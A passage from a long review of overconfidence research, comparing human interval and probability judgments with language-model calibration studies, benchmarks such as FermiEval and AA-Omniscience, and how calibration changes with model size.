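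People who consult experts don't expect this. McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked them to predict how often each group's 90% ranges had contained the truth. The students predicted about 75% for experts and about 48% for novices, which was nearly right for the novices but 31 points too high for the experts. They also correctly predicted that the experts' ranges would be narrower, so they seem to have assumed that the experts' extra knowledge would more than make up for the narrower ranges.

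### A lecture compared with feedback

Unlike these studies, Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000) changed knowledge and calibration separately in the same task. In it, 84 students who knew little about art saw 100 slides of artworks and judged how likely each was to come from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. One group then heard a 30-minute lecture on the features of each period. Each student in another group got a graph comparing their confidence with their accuracy and a few minutes of advice from an experimenter, mainly to avoid unwarranted extreme probabilities. A third group got neither. All three groups then judged another 100 slides.

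| Slides and training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, lecture | 57% | 71% | 18 points | 18 points |
| Hard, feedback on confidence | 56% | 58% | 19 points | 11 points |
| Hard, neither | 58% | 60% | 19 points | 17 points |
| Easy, lecture | 74% | 81% | 4 points | 11 points |
| Easy, feedback on confidence | 73% | 75% | 4 points | −2 points |
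| Easy, neither | 75% | 79% | 5 points | 2 points |

The lecture improved the students' accuracy, but it didn't reduce their overconfidence on the hard slides and significantly increased it on the easy ones. On the hard slides, their average confidence rose by about 15 points and their accuracy by 14. On the easy ones, confidence rose by about 14 points and accuracy by 7. Their confidence seems to have risen regardless of how much the lecture had helped.

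People are usually less overconfident on easier questions, so the lecture should have reduced overconfidence on the hard slides just by making them easier. After the lecture, students got 71% of the hard slides right, nearly matching their accuracy on the easy slides before it. But they were overconfident by 18 points on the hard slides, compared with 4 points on the easy slides before the lecture.

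An older experiment seemed to show the opposite. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people to tell European from American handwriting, which raised accuracy from 51% to 71% and also improved calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the better calibration to the task becoming easier, so Stone and Opel used both easy and hard slides.

The feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides by 8 points with almost no gain in accuracy. On the easy slides, the change wasn't significantly larger than in the group with no training. Since the students knew no more about art than before, the improvement must have come from how they judged or expressed their uncertainty. They may have learned how often they were wrong, which would fit the learned-uncertainty view, or they may just have followed the advice to avoid extreme numbers, which would fit the reporting view.

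People in another study improved quickly, which suggests that people learn something fairly simple from such feedback. Stone and Opel report that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of eleven sessions and discussed their calibration with them after each one. Most of the improvement came after the first session. A rule such as "say 80% when you feel 95% sure" would be enough to produce it.

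Feedback doesn't always reduce overconfidence, however. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, given five facts about each. In two experiments, neither telling participants the right answers nor giving them feedback on their calibration reduced their overconfidence. In a third, an enhanced version of the calibration feedback did reduce it, and participants relied more on a statistical formula that predicted better than they did.

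### Practitioners who get quick feedback

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who become well calibrated at work. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out within a day whether it rained, and makes many such forecasts every year. Prims and Moore conclude from research on forecasters and bridge players that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce all three kinds of overconfidence. This is good evidence for the learned-uncertainty view, because the practice teaches forecasters how often they are wrong as well as facts about the weather.

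They add that life rarely provides such feedback. Police officers, for instance, become more confident in their ability to detect lies as they gain experience, even though they rarely find out when they were wrong. An officer may wait years for a trial verdict, which may reveal little about whether a suspect lied on the night of the arrest.

Quick outcomes alone don't seem to be enough to correct overconfidence. The exchange-rate forecasters in Önkal and colleagues' study could check a one-day forecast the next day, yet their 90% ranges still missed about half the time. Rain forecasts are easy to score because all the days given a 70% chance can be grouped and compared with how often it rained. But someone whose range narrowly misses may remember it as a good forecast, and will discover that their ranges miss too often only by counting the misses.

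The comparison with weather forecasters is also somewhat unfair to the people in the other studies. Forecasters who state a chance of rain judge the probability of an event, as bridge players do when they estimate the chance of making a contract. Hansson and colleagues found a contrast between judging probabilities and producing ranges, so practice that makes people well calibrated about rain may not be enough to correct their ranges.

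In McKenzie and colleagues' review, the best results for ranges come from Tomassini and colleagues' study of professional auditors, who estimated balances in financial accounts. The auditors' 98% ranges contained the correct balance 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% ranges tended to be too wide. But the researchers had first trained them in detail to express uncertainty as a probability distribution, and let them revise their answers after further review and consultation. The study didn't include novices or auditors without this training for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the good calibration came from knowing about accounts.

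## Do language models judge from small samples?

The experiments on people are consistent with judgments based on four or five remembered cases, a limit usually explained by the size of short-term memory. Language models have no comparable limit. They can take in hundreds of pages at once, and their weights summarise far more cases than anyone could recall. A model can estimate Burma's population without listing any other countries. If small samples still explain a model's overconfidence, something other than memory capacity must be keeping those samples small.

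A language model might judge from a small sample in two ways. A question may prompt the model to use only part of the information stored in its weights, and a written answer usually follows one line of reasoning when the model could have followed several.

### Facts that models store but don't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested the first possibility with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They count it as known if the model can also answer questions about it in both directions without the passage. For example, the model must say where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third without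 reasoning first.

The definitions account for some of this gap. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes one of two tasks, but it has to pass all four questions to count as knowing the fact. If it passed each question 93% of the time, independently, it would still fail at least one of the four for a quarter of the facts. But GPT-5 also fell short of its encoding rate when each direction was scored separately. It recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed it.

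Models recall obscure facts less easily. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 85% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63% of those from the least visited. Storing more facts doesn't necessarily make them easier to recall. As Google's Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

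Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a more extreme version in three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They trained a probe on the models' activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any measure based on the models' outputs, by 40% on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts. As with Miao and Ungar's probe, this doesn't show that the model could have picked out the answer unaided.

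These studies show that the evidence a model uses can be much poorer than its stored knowledge, but not that this makes the model overconfident, because neither compares stated confidence with accuracy. A model that failed to recall a fact would still be calibrated if its confidence fell to match. When the right answer is missing from all thousand answers, the sample is skewed rather than small, and drawing more answers in the same way may only make a wrong answer look better supported.

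### The argument for metacognitive myopia in models

Skewed samples are the subject of Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, which applies Fiedler's account of human judgment to language models. The three psychologists treat a model as a very good statistical learner that takes its text at face value. It has no reliable way to check where its information came from (monitoring) or to discount what it shouldn't have used (control). They predict five symptoms:

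- relying on invalid sources
- giving repeated information too much weight
- neglecting base rates
- favouring whatever the training text mentions most
- confusing patterns in groups with patterns in individuals

An example with three imaginary collections of text about military spending shows the effect of repetition. Together, the collections contain four distinct arguments for raising spending and six against. All three contain the same four arguments in favour, but most of the arguments against appear in only one. A learner that counts every appearance therefore finds twelve in favour and ten against.

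The point about missing answers bears most directly on overconfidence. On a programming forum, people who know the solution to a problem post it, and people who don't know usually post nothing. A model trained on the forum sees many confident answers and few admissions of ignorance, so it may learn to answer questions that nobody could answer. More text from the same forum would still contain few such admissions.

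Scholten and colleagues report no new experiment. For the first three symptoms, they rely on earlier studies of bias, such as findings that models link "he" with prestigious jobs more strongly than employment figures justify. Those studies show that models have absorbed skewed text, but they don't show that a lack of monitoring is the reason. In a later revision, the researchers describe the last two symptoms as exploratory predictions.

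Their claim that models lack monitoring also seems too strong. Miao and Ungar's probes and Nguyen and colleagues' study of abstaining suggest that models do some monitoring but have poor control. The argument concerns biased samples of any size, so evidence for it wouldn't show that models judge from only a few cases.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Incoherent probabilities might be a more direct sign of sampling. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a day is rainy, a 20% chance that it is cold but not rainy, and therefore a 50% chance that it is rainy or cold. A judge who reports raw frequencies from small samples will get these right on average, but the Bayesian sampler pulls each estimate towards 50%. With four mental samples and β = 1, its average estimates are 37%, 30% and 50%. The first two add up to 67%, 17 points more than the third.

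Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. Their questions covered 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. All four models broke the rules of probability in the same direction as people, and the larger model in each family broke them less. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers varied most for events of moderate probability, as they do in people and as the Bayesian sampler predicts.

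Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian sampler because training to predict text can be written as a form of Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that the rival misremembering model fits their data equally well. Under that model, a judge who misread one sample in six would give the same average estimates in the example. A model that answered 50% to everything would also err in this direction. Even if the Bayesian sampler is right, it makes probabilities too moderate, the opposite of overconfidence.

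The strongest recent models are much more coherent. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models sets of records, such as a news source's track record, and asked how likely a claim was to be true. In separate prompts, Potash asked how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the claim was to be true if the source was careful and if it was careless. If a model is coherent, combining these answers should give the same probability as its direct answer. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average.

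Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, which helps to separate chance variation from stable inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. When Potash averaged over the wordings, GLM's gaps mostly disappeared, as they would if they came from random samples, while Gemini's mostly remained. The direct answers also tended to be higher than the combined ones in Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro but lower in Gemini, so a way of sampling shared by all language models is unlikely to explain the gaps.

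### Ranges that stop widening

Tests that ask models for ranges are the closest match to the experiments on people. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such test, FermiEval, which uses Science Olympiad questions that call for a rough estimate, to the nearest power of ten. One asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (10¹³). The researchers asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. The 99% ranges contained the answer only 65% of the time on average, and the hit rate was about the same at every confidence level. Several open models were also overconfident.

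Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction, which uses past misses to decide how much to widen future ranges. With 500 practice questions whose answers are known, for example, the method measures how far each answer falls outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if the answer falls inside. It then extends both ends of every new range by the 496th smallest of these distances. This gives a hit rate of at least 99% on average, provided the new questions are like the old ones. The correction brought the hit rates close to the requested levels. It would have done so whatever had made the ranges too narrow, so its success doesn't show why they were too narrow.

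The researchers' own explanation is a "perception tunnel". They suppose that a model has a full distribution of possible answers but draws on only one slice of it in each reply, which it treats as the whole. If the slice holds a share β of the probability and can lie anywhere in the distribution, a range at confidence level *c* covers a share *c* of the slice. The hit rate is therefore

*c* × β.

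With β = 65%, coverage rises only from 59% for a 90% range to 65% for a 99.8% range, close to the flat pattern in FermiEval. Epstein and colleagues present the theory as an assumption and don't test it separately.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a written chain of reasoning might create the tunnel. Suppose a model could estimate the pennies in two ways, one leading to 10¹¹ and the other to 10¹³, and is equally likely to start on either. Before it writes anything, its uncertainty covers both answers. After writing out one calculation, it may give nearly all its probability to that result, even though the other method was just as plausible. They propose measuring how much uncertainty falls after the reasoning, but report no measurements. A fall wouldn't prove overconfidence, since good reasoning also makes a model more certain.

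Small samples would produce a similar plateau. A range taken directly from remembered cases has a hit rate of at most 60% with four cases or 67% with five, whatever confidence level is requested, so the 65% in FermiEval looks remarkably like the human result. But many other mechanisms could produce 65%, including a habit of giving ranges of a certain width. Epstein and colleagues also required whole powers of ten, so a small increase in uncertainty might not have changed the answer.

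### Asking for less confidence

If models form ranges from a few cases or a slice of a distribution, they should at least give narrower ranges when asked for less confidence. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on nearly 7,000 numerical questions about finance, medicine and general academic subjects. They asked for ranges at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%, with a separate prompt for each. The table compares GPT-4o mini's hit rates with the predictions of two of the theories. The naïve judge in the fifth column is the one from the temperature example.

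| Confidence requested | Academic subjects | Medicine | Finance | Naïve judge with four cases | Slice with β = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 60% | 17% | 44% | 39% |
| 80% | 68% | 61% | 18% | 61% | 52% |
| 90% | 68% | 60% | 19% | 71% | 59% |
| 95% | 67% | 60% | 21% | 77% | 62% |

GPT-4o mini's hit rates barely changed as the requested confidence level rose, while both theories predict a large increase. On the academic questions, the model was underconfident at 60% and badly overconfident at 95%. A slice of a calibrated distribution can't produce underconfidence, because *c* × β is never more than *c*. The model seems instead to give ranges of a similar size whatever confidence level is requested. Yaniv and Foster found a similar pattern in people.

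Bahaj and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a range's width and the requested confidence. This is weaker evidence than the hit rates because the answers ran from single digits to trillions, so a few enormous ranges could hide a consistent change in the rest. Relative to the size of the numbers, the models' ranges were wider on subjects where the models were less accurate. The models seem to have adjusted their ranges somewhat for how hard a question was but been unable to adjust them to the requested confidence.

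In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven more recent models to forecast quantities in the news, such as the silver shortage in 2025. The models gave wider ranges when asked for more confidence and when their estimates were less accurate. But they were still overprecise. Even when they could search a collection of news articles, their 90% ranges contained the true value only 61.5% to 79.1% of the time. The fixed ranges in the earlier study may therefore be a weakness of the two models it tested, while overprecision is more general.

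### Misses too frequent for small samples

Some hit rates are too low for small samples alone to explain. If only two cases are drawn at random, the range between them contains a new value a third of the time. GPT-4o mini had a lower hit rate than that on finance. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges had hit rates of 9% to 44%.

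One reason was that the models' estimates were biased. For percentages from an American health survey, the median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. If a model draws on information about illness that is this biased, a larger sample of it would give a narrower range that is just as wrong.

The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Some asked for "a 95% confidence interval", which in published surveys describes the error from questioning only some of the population. In a random survey of 5,000 people in which 40% say yes, that error is about 1.4 points either way. A model that imitates published surveys will give a range about that narrow even when its own estimate could be off by 20 points. This would be a fault in reporting, since the model would be answering a different question from the one the researchers meant.

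Models also give ranges that are too narrow when they have the evidence available. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents on estimating the effects of causes from data. Of the agents' 95% ranges that missed the true effect, 72% were centred about right but too narrow. The agents had the data, so limited recall is an unlikely explanation. Small samples shift the centre of a range as well as shrinking it, so the high share of well-centred ranges among the misses suggests that the agents misjudged or misreported the error in their estimates.

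### How to tell the explanations apart

Asking a model the same question repeatedly could help distinguish truncated sampling from a reporting habit. Its ranges should move around if it draws on a different part of what it knows each time, but stay in roughly the same place if it has a full, calibrated distribution and habitually reports only the middle.

Epstein and colleagues prove a result that makes this a precise test. The model is asked the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, and gives a 90% range each time. The pooled range runs from the 5th percentile of the lower limits to the 95th percentile of the upper limits. If the tunnel theory is right, this pooled range has a 90% hit rate, whatever the size of the slice.

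With β = 65%, for example, a slice can start anywhere from the bottom of the distribution to its 35th percentile. The lower limit of a 90% range leaves out the bottom 5% of the slice, which is 3.25% of the whole distribution. The lower limits are therefore spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles. The value 5% of the way along is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, where the lower limit of a calibrated 90% range should be. The upper limits work the same way. If the model merely tends to report narrow ranges, pooling those ranges should leave the hit rate about the same.

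A second test would distinguish truncation from small but fair samples. The tester would give the model a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile of its distribution and ask how likely the range is to contain the answer. A judge with four fairly drawn cases, as in Hansson and colleagues' experiments, should say 50% on average. A model that uses one slice at a time should give a higher probability, because every slice includes the centre and most leave out at least one of the tails. The table gives the predictions for a quantity that follows a bell curve.

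| Explanation | Average probability given to the middle half | Hit rate after pooling many 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Four fairly drawn cases, uncorrected | 50% | 97–99% |
| A different 65% slice each time | 73% | 90% |
| Calibrated belief with a habit of narrow ranges | 50% | Little change |

Pooling overshoots for small samples because the most extreme lower limits come from unusually low or widely spread sets of four. Researchers can't see a model's full distribution, so they would have to estimate it to choose the middle half. The pooling test needs only repeated answers and an answer key, but its predictions assume that the underlying distribution is calibrated.

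FermiEval offers some evidence that models have wider distributions than they report. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for a single power of ten and built a range from the token probabilities of the possible answers. These ranges contained the true answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the 90%, 95% and 99% confidence levels, compared with 63%, 59% and 64% for the ranges the model stated. A habit of reporting narrow ranges could explain the difference. But the model could write brief reasoning before it stated a range, whereas the token probabilities came from the first token of its answer, so committing to one line of reasoning could explain the difference just as well.

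Bahaj and colleagues collected repeated ranges from GPT-4o mini, though too few for the full pooling test. They combined three answers to each question by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. Under the tunnel theory, this should raise the hit rate by (1 − β)/2, which is half the share of the distribution that a single slice leaves out. On the academic questions, 90% ranges had a hit rate of 68%, which implies that β is 76% and that combining three answers should raise the hit rate to 80%.

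| Questions | One range | Three combined, predicted by the tunnel theory | Three combined, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects | 68% | 80% | 76% |
| Medicine | 60% | 77% | 71% |
| Finance | 19% | 58% | 35% |

The ranges moved between answers, which rules out a perfectly fixed reporting habit. But they moved less than the tunnel theory predicts, especially on finance, where most of the error seems to have been common to all three answers. These figures are consistent with a reporting habit that has some random variation, and also with truncated sampling from a distribution that was already too narrow or in the wrong place.

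## Does calibration improve as language models grow?

Suppose a language model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right. A larger version also assigns 90% to every answer but gets 80% of the same questions right. The gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk from 40 points to 10, but only because accuracy rose. The larger model still assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers, so its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers to check.

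The improvement also disappears on a harder test. If the developer picks questions that the larger model gets right only half the time, the gap returns to 40 points. This can easily happen, because test designers tend to drop questions that most models can answer.

The evidence would be stronger if the larger model were less confident in its wrong answers but stayed confident in its right ones, which would raise its AUROC. It would also be stronger if the larger model were less overconfident than the smaller one when given harder questions, chosen to be as difficult for it as the original ones were for the smaller model.

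### Small models that always sound sure

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models each answered 1,271 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and 617 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They stated a percentage confidence with each answer.

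Larger models were more accurate in every family, and their calibration errors were generally smaller. But median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Shen concludes that calibration improves because accuracy rises towards a fixed level of confidence, much as in the example above. The table gives results for the three Gemma models and for the smallest and largest Qwen models, with calibration error in percentage points.

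| Model | Science: accuracy | Science: error | Science: AUROC | Misconceptions: accuracy | Misconceptions: error | Misconceptions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 25.5% | 68.7 | 0.52 | 23.7% | 67.5 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 72.6% | 22.4 | 0.54 | 41.2% | 54.1 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 89.2% | 6.8 | 0.51 | 67.1% | 26.2 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 33.7% | 49.7 | 0.52 | 22.4% | 63.1 | 0.48 |
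| Qwen2.5, 14B | 91.8% | 2.3 | 0.66 | 78.5% | 12.9 | 0.63 |

The Gemma models on the science questions come closest to the example. Expected calibration error is at least average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus the error. That limit is 94% for the smallest model, 95% for the middle one and 96% for the largest. The largest model's calibration error was only 6.8 points, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

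Fixed confidence doesn't explain everything, though. In the Qwen family, AUROC rose from about chance in the smallest model to 0.66 and 0.63 in the largest. This gain has some practical use. When Shen let Qwen2.5-14B answer only the 44% of misconception questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.2%. The Llama models showed no such gain, with AUROC staying between 0.47 and 0.54 from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

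Shen's figures also allow a rough comparison between models with similar accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B got 69% of the misconception questions right, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version got 67% of the science questions right. Both had a calibration error of 21 points, so the larger model was no better calibrated when the questions were about as hard for it. Another pair suggests that larger models are better calibrated. The 14-billion-parameter version had an error of 13 points on the misconception questions, while the 3-billion-parameter version had an error of 23 points on the science questions, although their accuracy differed by only 3.5 points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the tests contain different kinds of questions, and wrong answers based on popular misconceptions encourage confidence.

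Calibration error can be reduced without using a larger model. Shen used 200 graded questions from each test to fit a formula that converts a model's stated confidence into a more realistic figure. For the smallest Qwen model on the science test, the error fell from 49.7 points to 2.2. The formula didn't add to the model's knowledge of science. It also keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC was still 0.52 and the confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In effect, the corrected confidence was close to the model's overall accuracy, about a third, whatever the question.

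In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen started with, the right answer was always the first option. A weak model that tended to choose A would have looked accurate, and therefore better calibrated, which could have distorted the comparison between model sizes. Shen shuffled the options before testing the models.

### Larger models and better-centred ranges

Ranges have the same weakness as percentages. If a model always gives ranges of about the same width, those ranges will contain the true value more often as its estimates improve, even if it has learned nothing about how large its errors are.

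Hobor and colleagues had language models estimate population statistics and found that larger models had higher hit rates. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% ranges contained the truth 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 reached 20.0%, against 14.8% for a smaller model in the GPT-5 family. Companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the researchers inferred relative size from each company's product tiers.

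Better estimates could account for most of the difference in hit rate between the Claude models. Haiku's typical estimate was off by about 91% of the true value, and Opus's by about 23%. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the truth, Haiku's hit rate of 9.5% implies that its ranges typically extended about 16% of the true value either side of the estimate. Ranges of that width around Opus's estimates would have a hit rate of about 36%. The real errors were often biased, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that wider ranges added just 6 or 7 percentage points to Opus's hit rate.

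Hobor and colleagues also varied how much models reasoned before answering, using low, medium and high settings for most of the nine reasoning models. Across all models, more reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates but didn't significantly change the hit rate or the size of the errors. Results for individual models were mixed. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium. DeepSeek-Reasoner's rose from 6% at low effort to 24% at high, but at low effort it gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions, usually because it reached its token limit while still reasoning. The questions it did answer were probably easier.

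Other researchers have compared models of different sizes using confidence stated as a percentage. Hobor and colleagues describe a study by Wen and colleagues in which small models were overconfident throughout, while larger ones were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. People show the same pattern as the larger models, but so would a model that stated 85% for everything, once it got more than 85% of the easy questions right. Hobor and colleagues also cite a study by Sun and colleagues, which found that as models became less certain, their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy, leaving them overconfident by 20 to 60 points.

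### Drift in generated text

Cao and colleagues studied a different kind of calibration and found that it improves very slowly with model size. They compared a model's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about each next token as it writes, with its log loss on human text. The two should be equal. Text becomes incoherent if entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low. Base models' entropy drifts too high as they write.

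The researchers measured the gap in four families of models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, as they continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and computer programs. The gap changed roughly in proportion to

(model size)^*b*,

where *b* is called the scaling exponent. It averaged about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces the gap by about 11% for prose and by half for code. At that rate, halving the gap for prose would take a model a million times larger.

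The average combines different results for older and newer models. In Llama 2 and Pythia, the exponent for prose was around zero, so larger models drifted as much as smaller ones. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it was about −0.13, so a model 200 times larger would drift half as much. Cao and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from changes in training data, particularly a late stage of pretraining on better and less varied text.

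They explain the slow improvement with a simple model in which a text generator goes off course whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. Suppose the *i*th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α. With *m* tokens of training text, the chance of producing a token seen only once is roughly proportional to

*m*^(1/α − 1).

For prose, α is about 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more training text hardly reduces the chance. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3, close to the measured −0.3. Prose contains so many rare words that reading more of it keeps turning up new ones. If the same is true of ideas, as Cao and colleagues suggest, a model can learn a great deal and still have seen part of what it knows only once. Its stored knowledge would then rest partly on small samples, though the researchers caution that three collections of text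 aren't enough to establish the pattern.

These exponents don't describe confidence in answers, and a model can drift over a thousand tokens of a story yet be well calibrated when it answers a question in one word. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration on short answers in base models with under a billion parameters, and Kadavath and colleagues had found it earlier in large ones. The drift is also toward too much uncertainty, the opposite of overconfidence. But the largest models that Cao and colleagues tested had too little entropy after they were trained to follow instructions.

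### AA-Omniscience

A test can also check whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, instead of asking for its confidence as a percentage. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. One question is which Arkansas county contained the farm in a 1963 court case, and the correct answer is Faulkner County.

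An AI agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. Models answer without searching or using other tools. The instructions ask for just the answer, and add that it's better to admit not knowing than to get the answer wrong. A second model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in those four groups, the three main scores are:

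- accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index subtracts a point for each error, so a guess is worth making only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that never answers scores zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the paper.

Here are four of the first results, per 100 questions. The reported scores imply the figures that Jackson and colleagues don't state directly.

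| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 42% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus answered nearly as many correctly and guessed less, so it had the highest index, 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many correctly as the others, but it usually avoided giving a wrong answer on the rest.

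Jackson and colleagues also compared open models of known size. Larger models were clearly more accurate, but they didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Greater size therefore reliably adds knowledge, but it may not stop a model from guessing when it lacks the answer. Some smaller models, such as Nemotron Nano 9B V2, scored higher on the index than models of similar or larger size.

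### Why the hallucination rate isn't a calibration error

The hallucination rate excludes the questions a model gets right and measures how often it gives a wrong answer on the rest. Each model's rate therefore covers a different set of questions, which shrinks as the model learns more.

The rate also doesn't measure how far users can trust the answers they get. In the table, GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's, but when either model gave an answer that was plainly right or wrong, it was right a little over 40% of the time. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers mainly because it answered far fewer questions.

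Even a perfectly calibrated model's hallucination rate can rise as it learns. Suppose a model's confidence in its best answers to 200 questions is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and it answers whenever it is at least 50% sure, which maximises its index. It answers 100 questions with an average confidence of 75%, so it gets 75 right and 25 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 20%, because it answered 25 of the 125 questions it didn't get right and declined the other 100. After more training, its confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so it answers all 200 questions and gets 150 right and 50 wrong. Its hallucination rate is now 100%, because it no longer declines any questions. But it is still perfectly calibrated, and its index has doubled from 25 to 50.

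A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good calibration either. A model can get a rate close to zero by declining almost every question, even if its refusals are unrelated to which questions it could have answered. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on an earlier version of the leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The next lowest was 12%.

Calculating calibration error requires a confidence for each answer, which AA-Omniscience doesn't collect. Its instructions also don't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so one model that is 60% sure might answer while another that is equally sure declines, even if both are perfectly calibrated. The finding that larger models don't have lower hallucination rates is therefore compatible with better, worse or unchanged calibration.

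### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others, so the scores aren't directly comparable with older ones. Removing questions that a model got right lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate. Replacing questions it didn't get right can raise or lower that rate.

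On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the models that know the most still differ widely in how often they guess. In October 2026, it listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

The most accurate model on that list, Claude Fable 5.1, guessed far more often. Its accuracy was 68% and its net score (the new name for the index) was 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable gave more right answers but also far more wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

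Hallucination rates can also change greatly from one model to the next with little change in knowledge. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. Google's models seem to have changed even more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, so it got about 53% of the questions right and 40% wrong, a hallucination rate of more than 80%. The two Gemini 4 models had rates of 4% and 11% on the newer version of the test, but new questions are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

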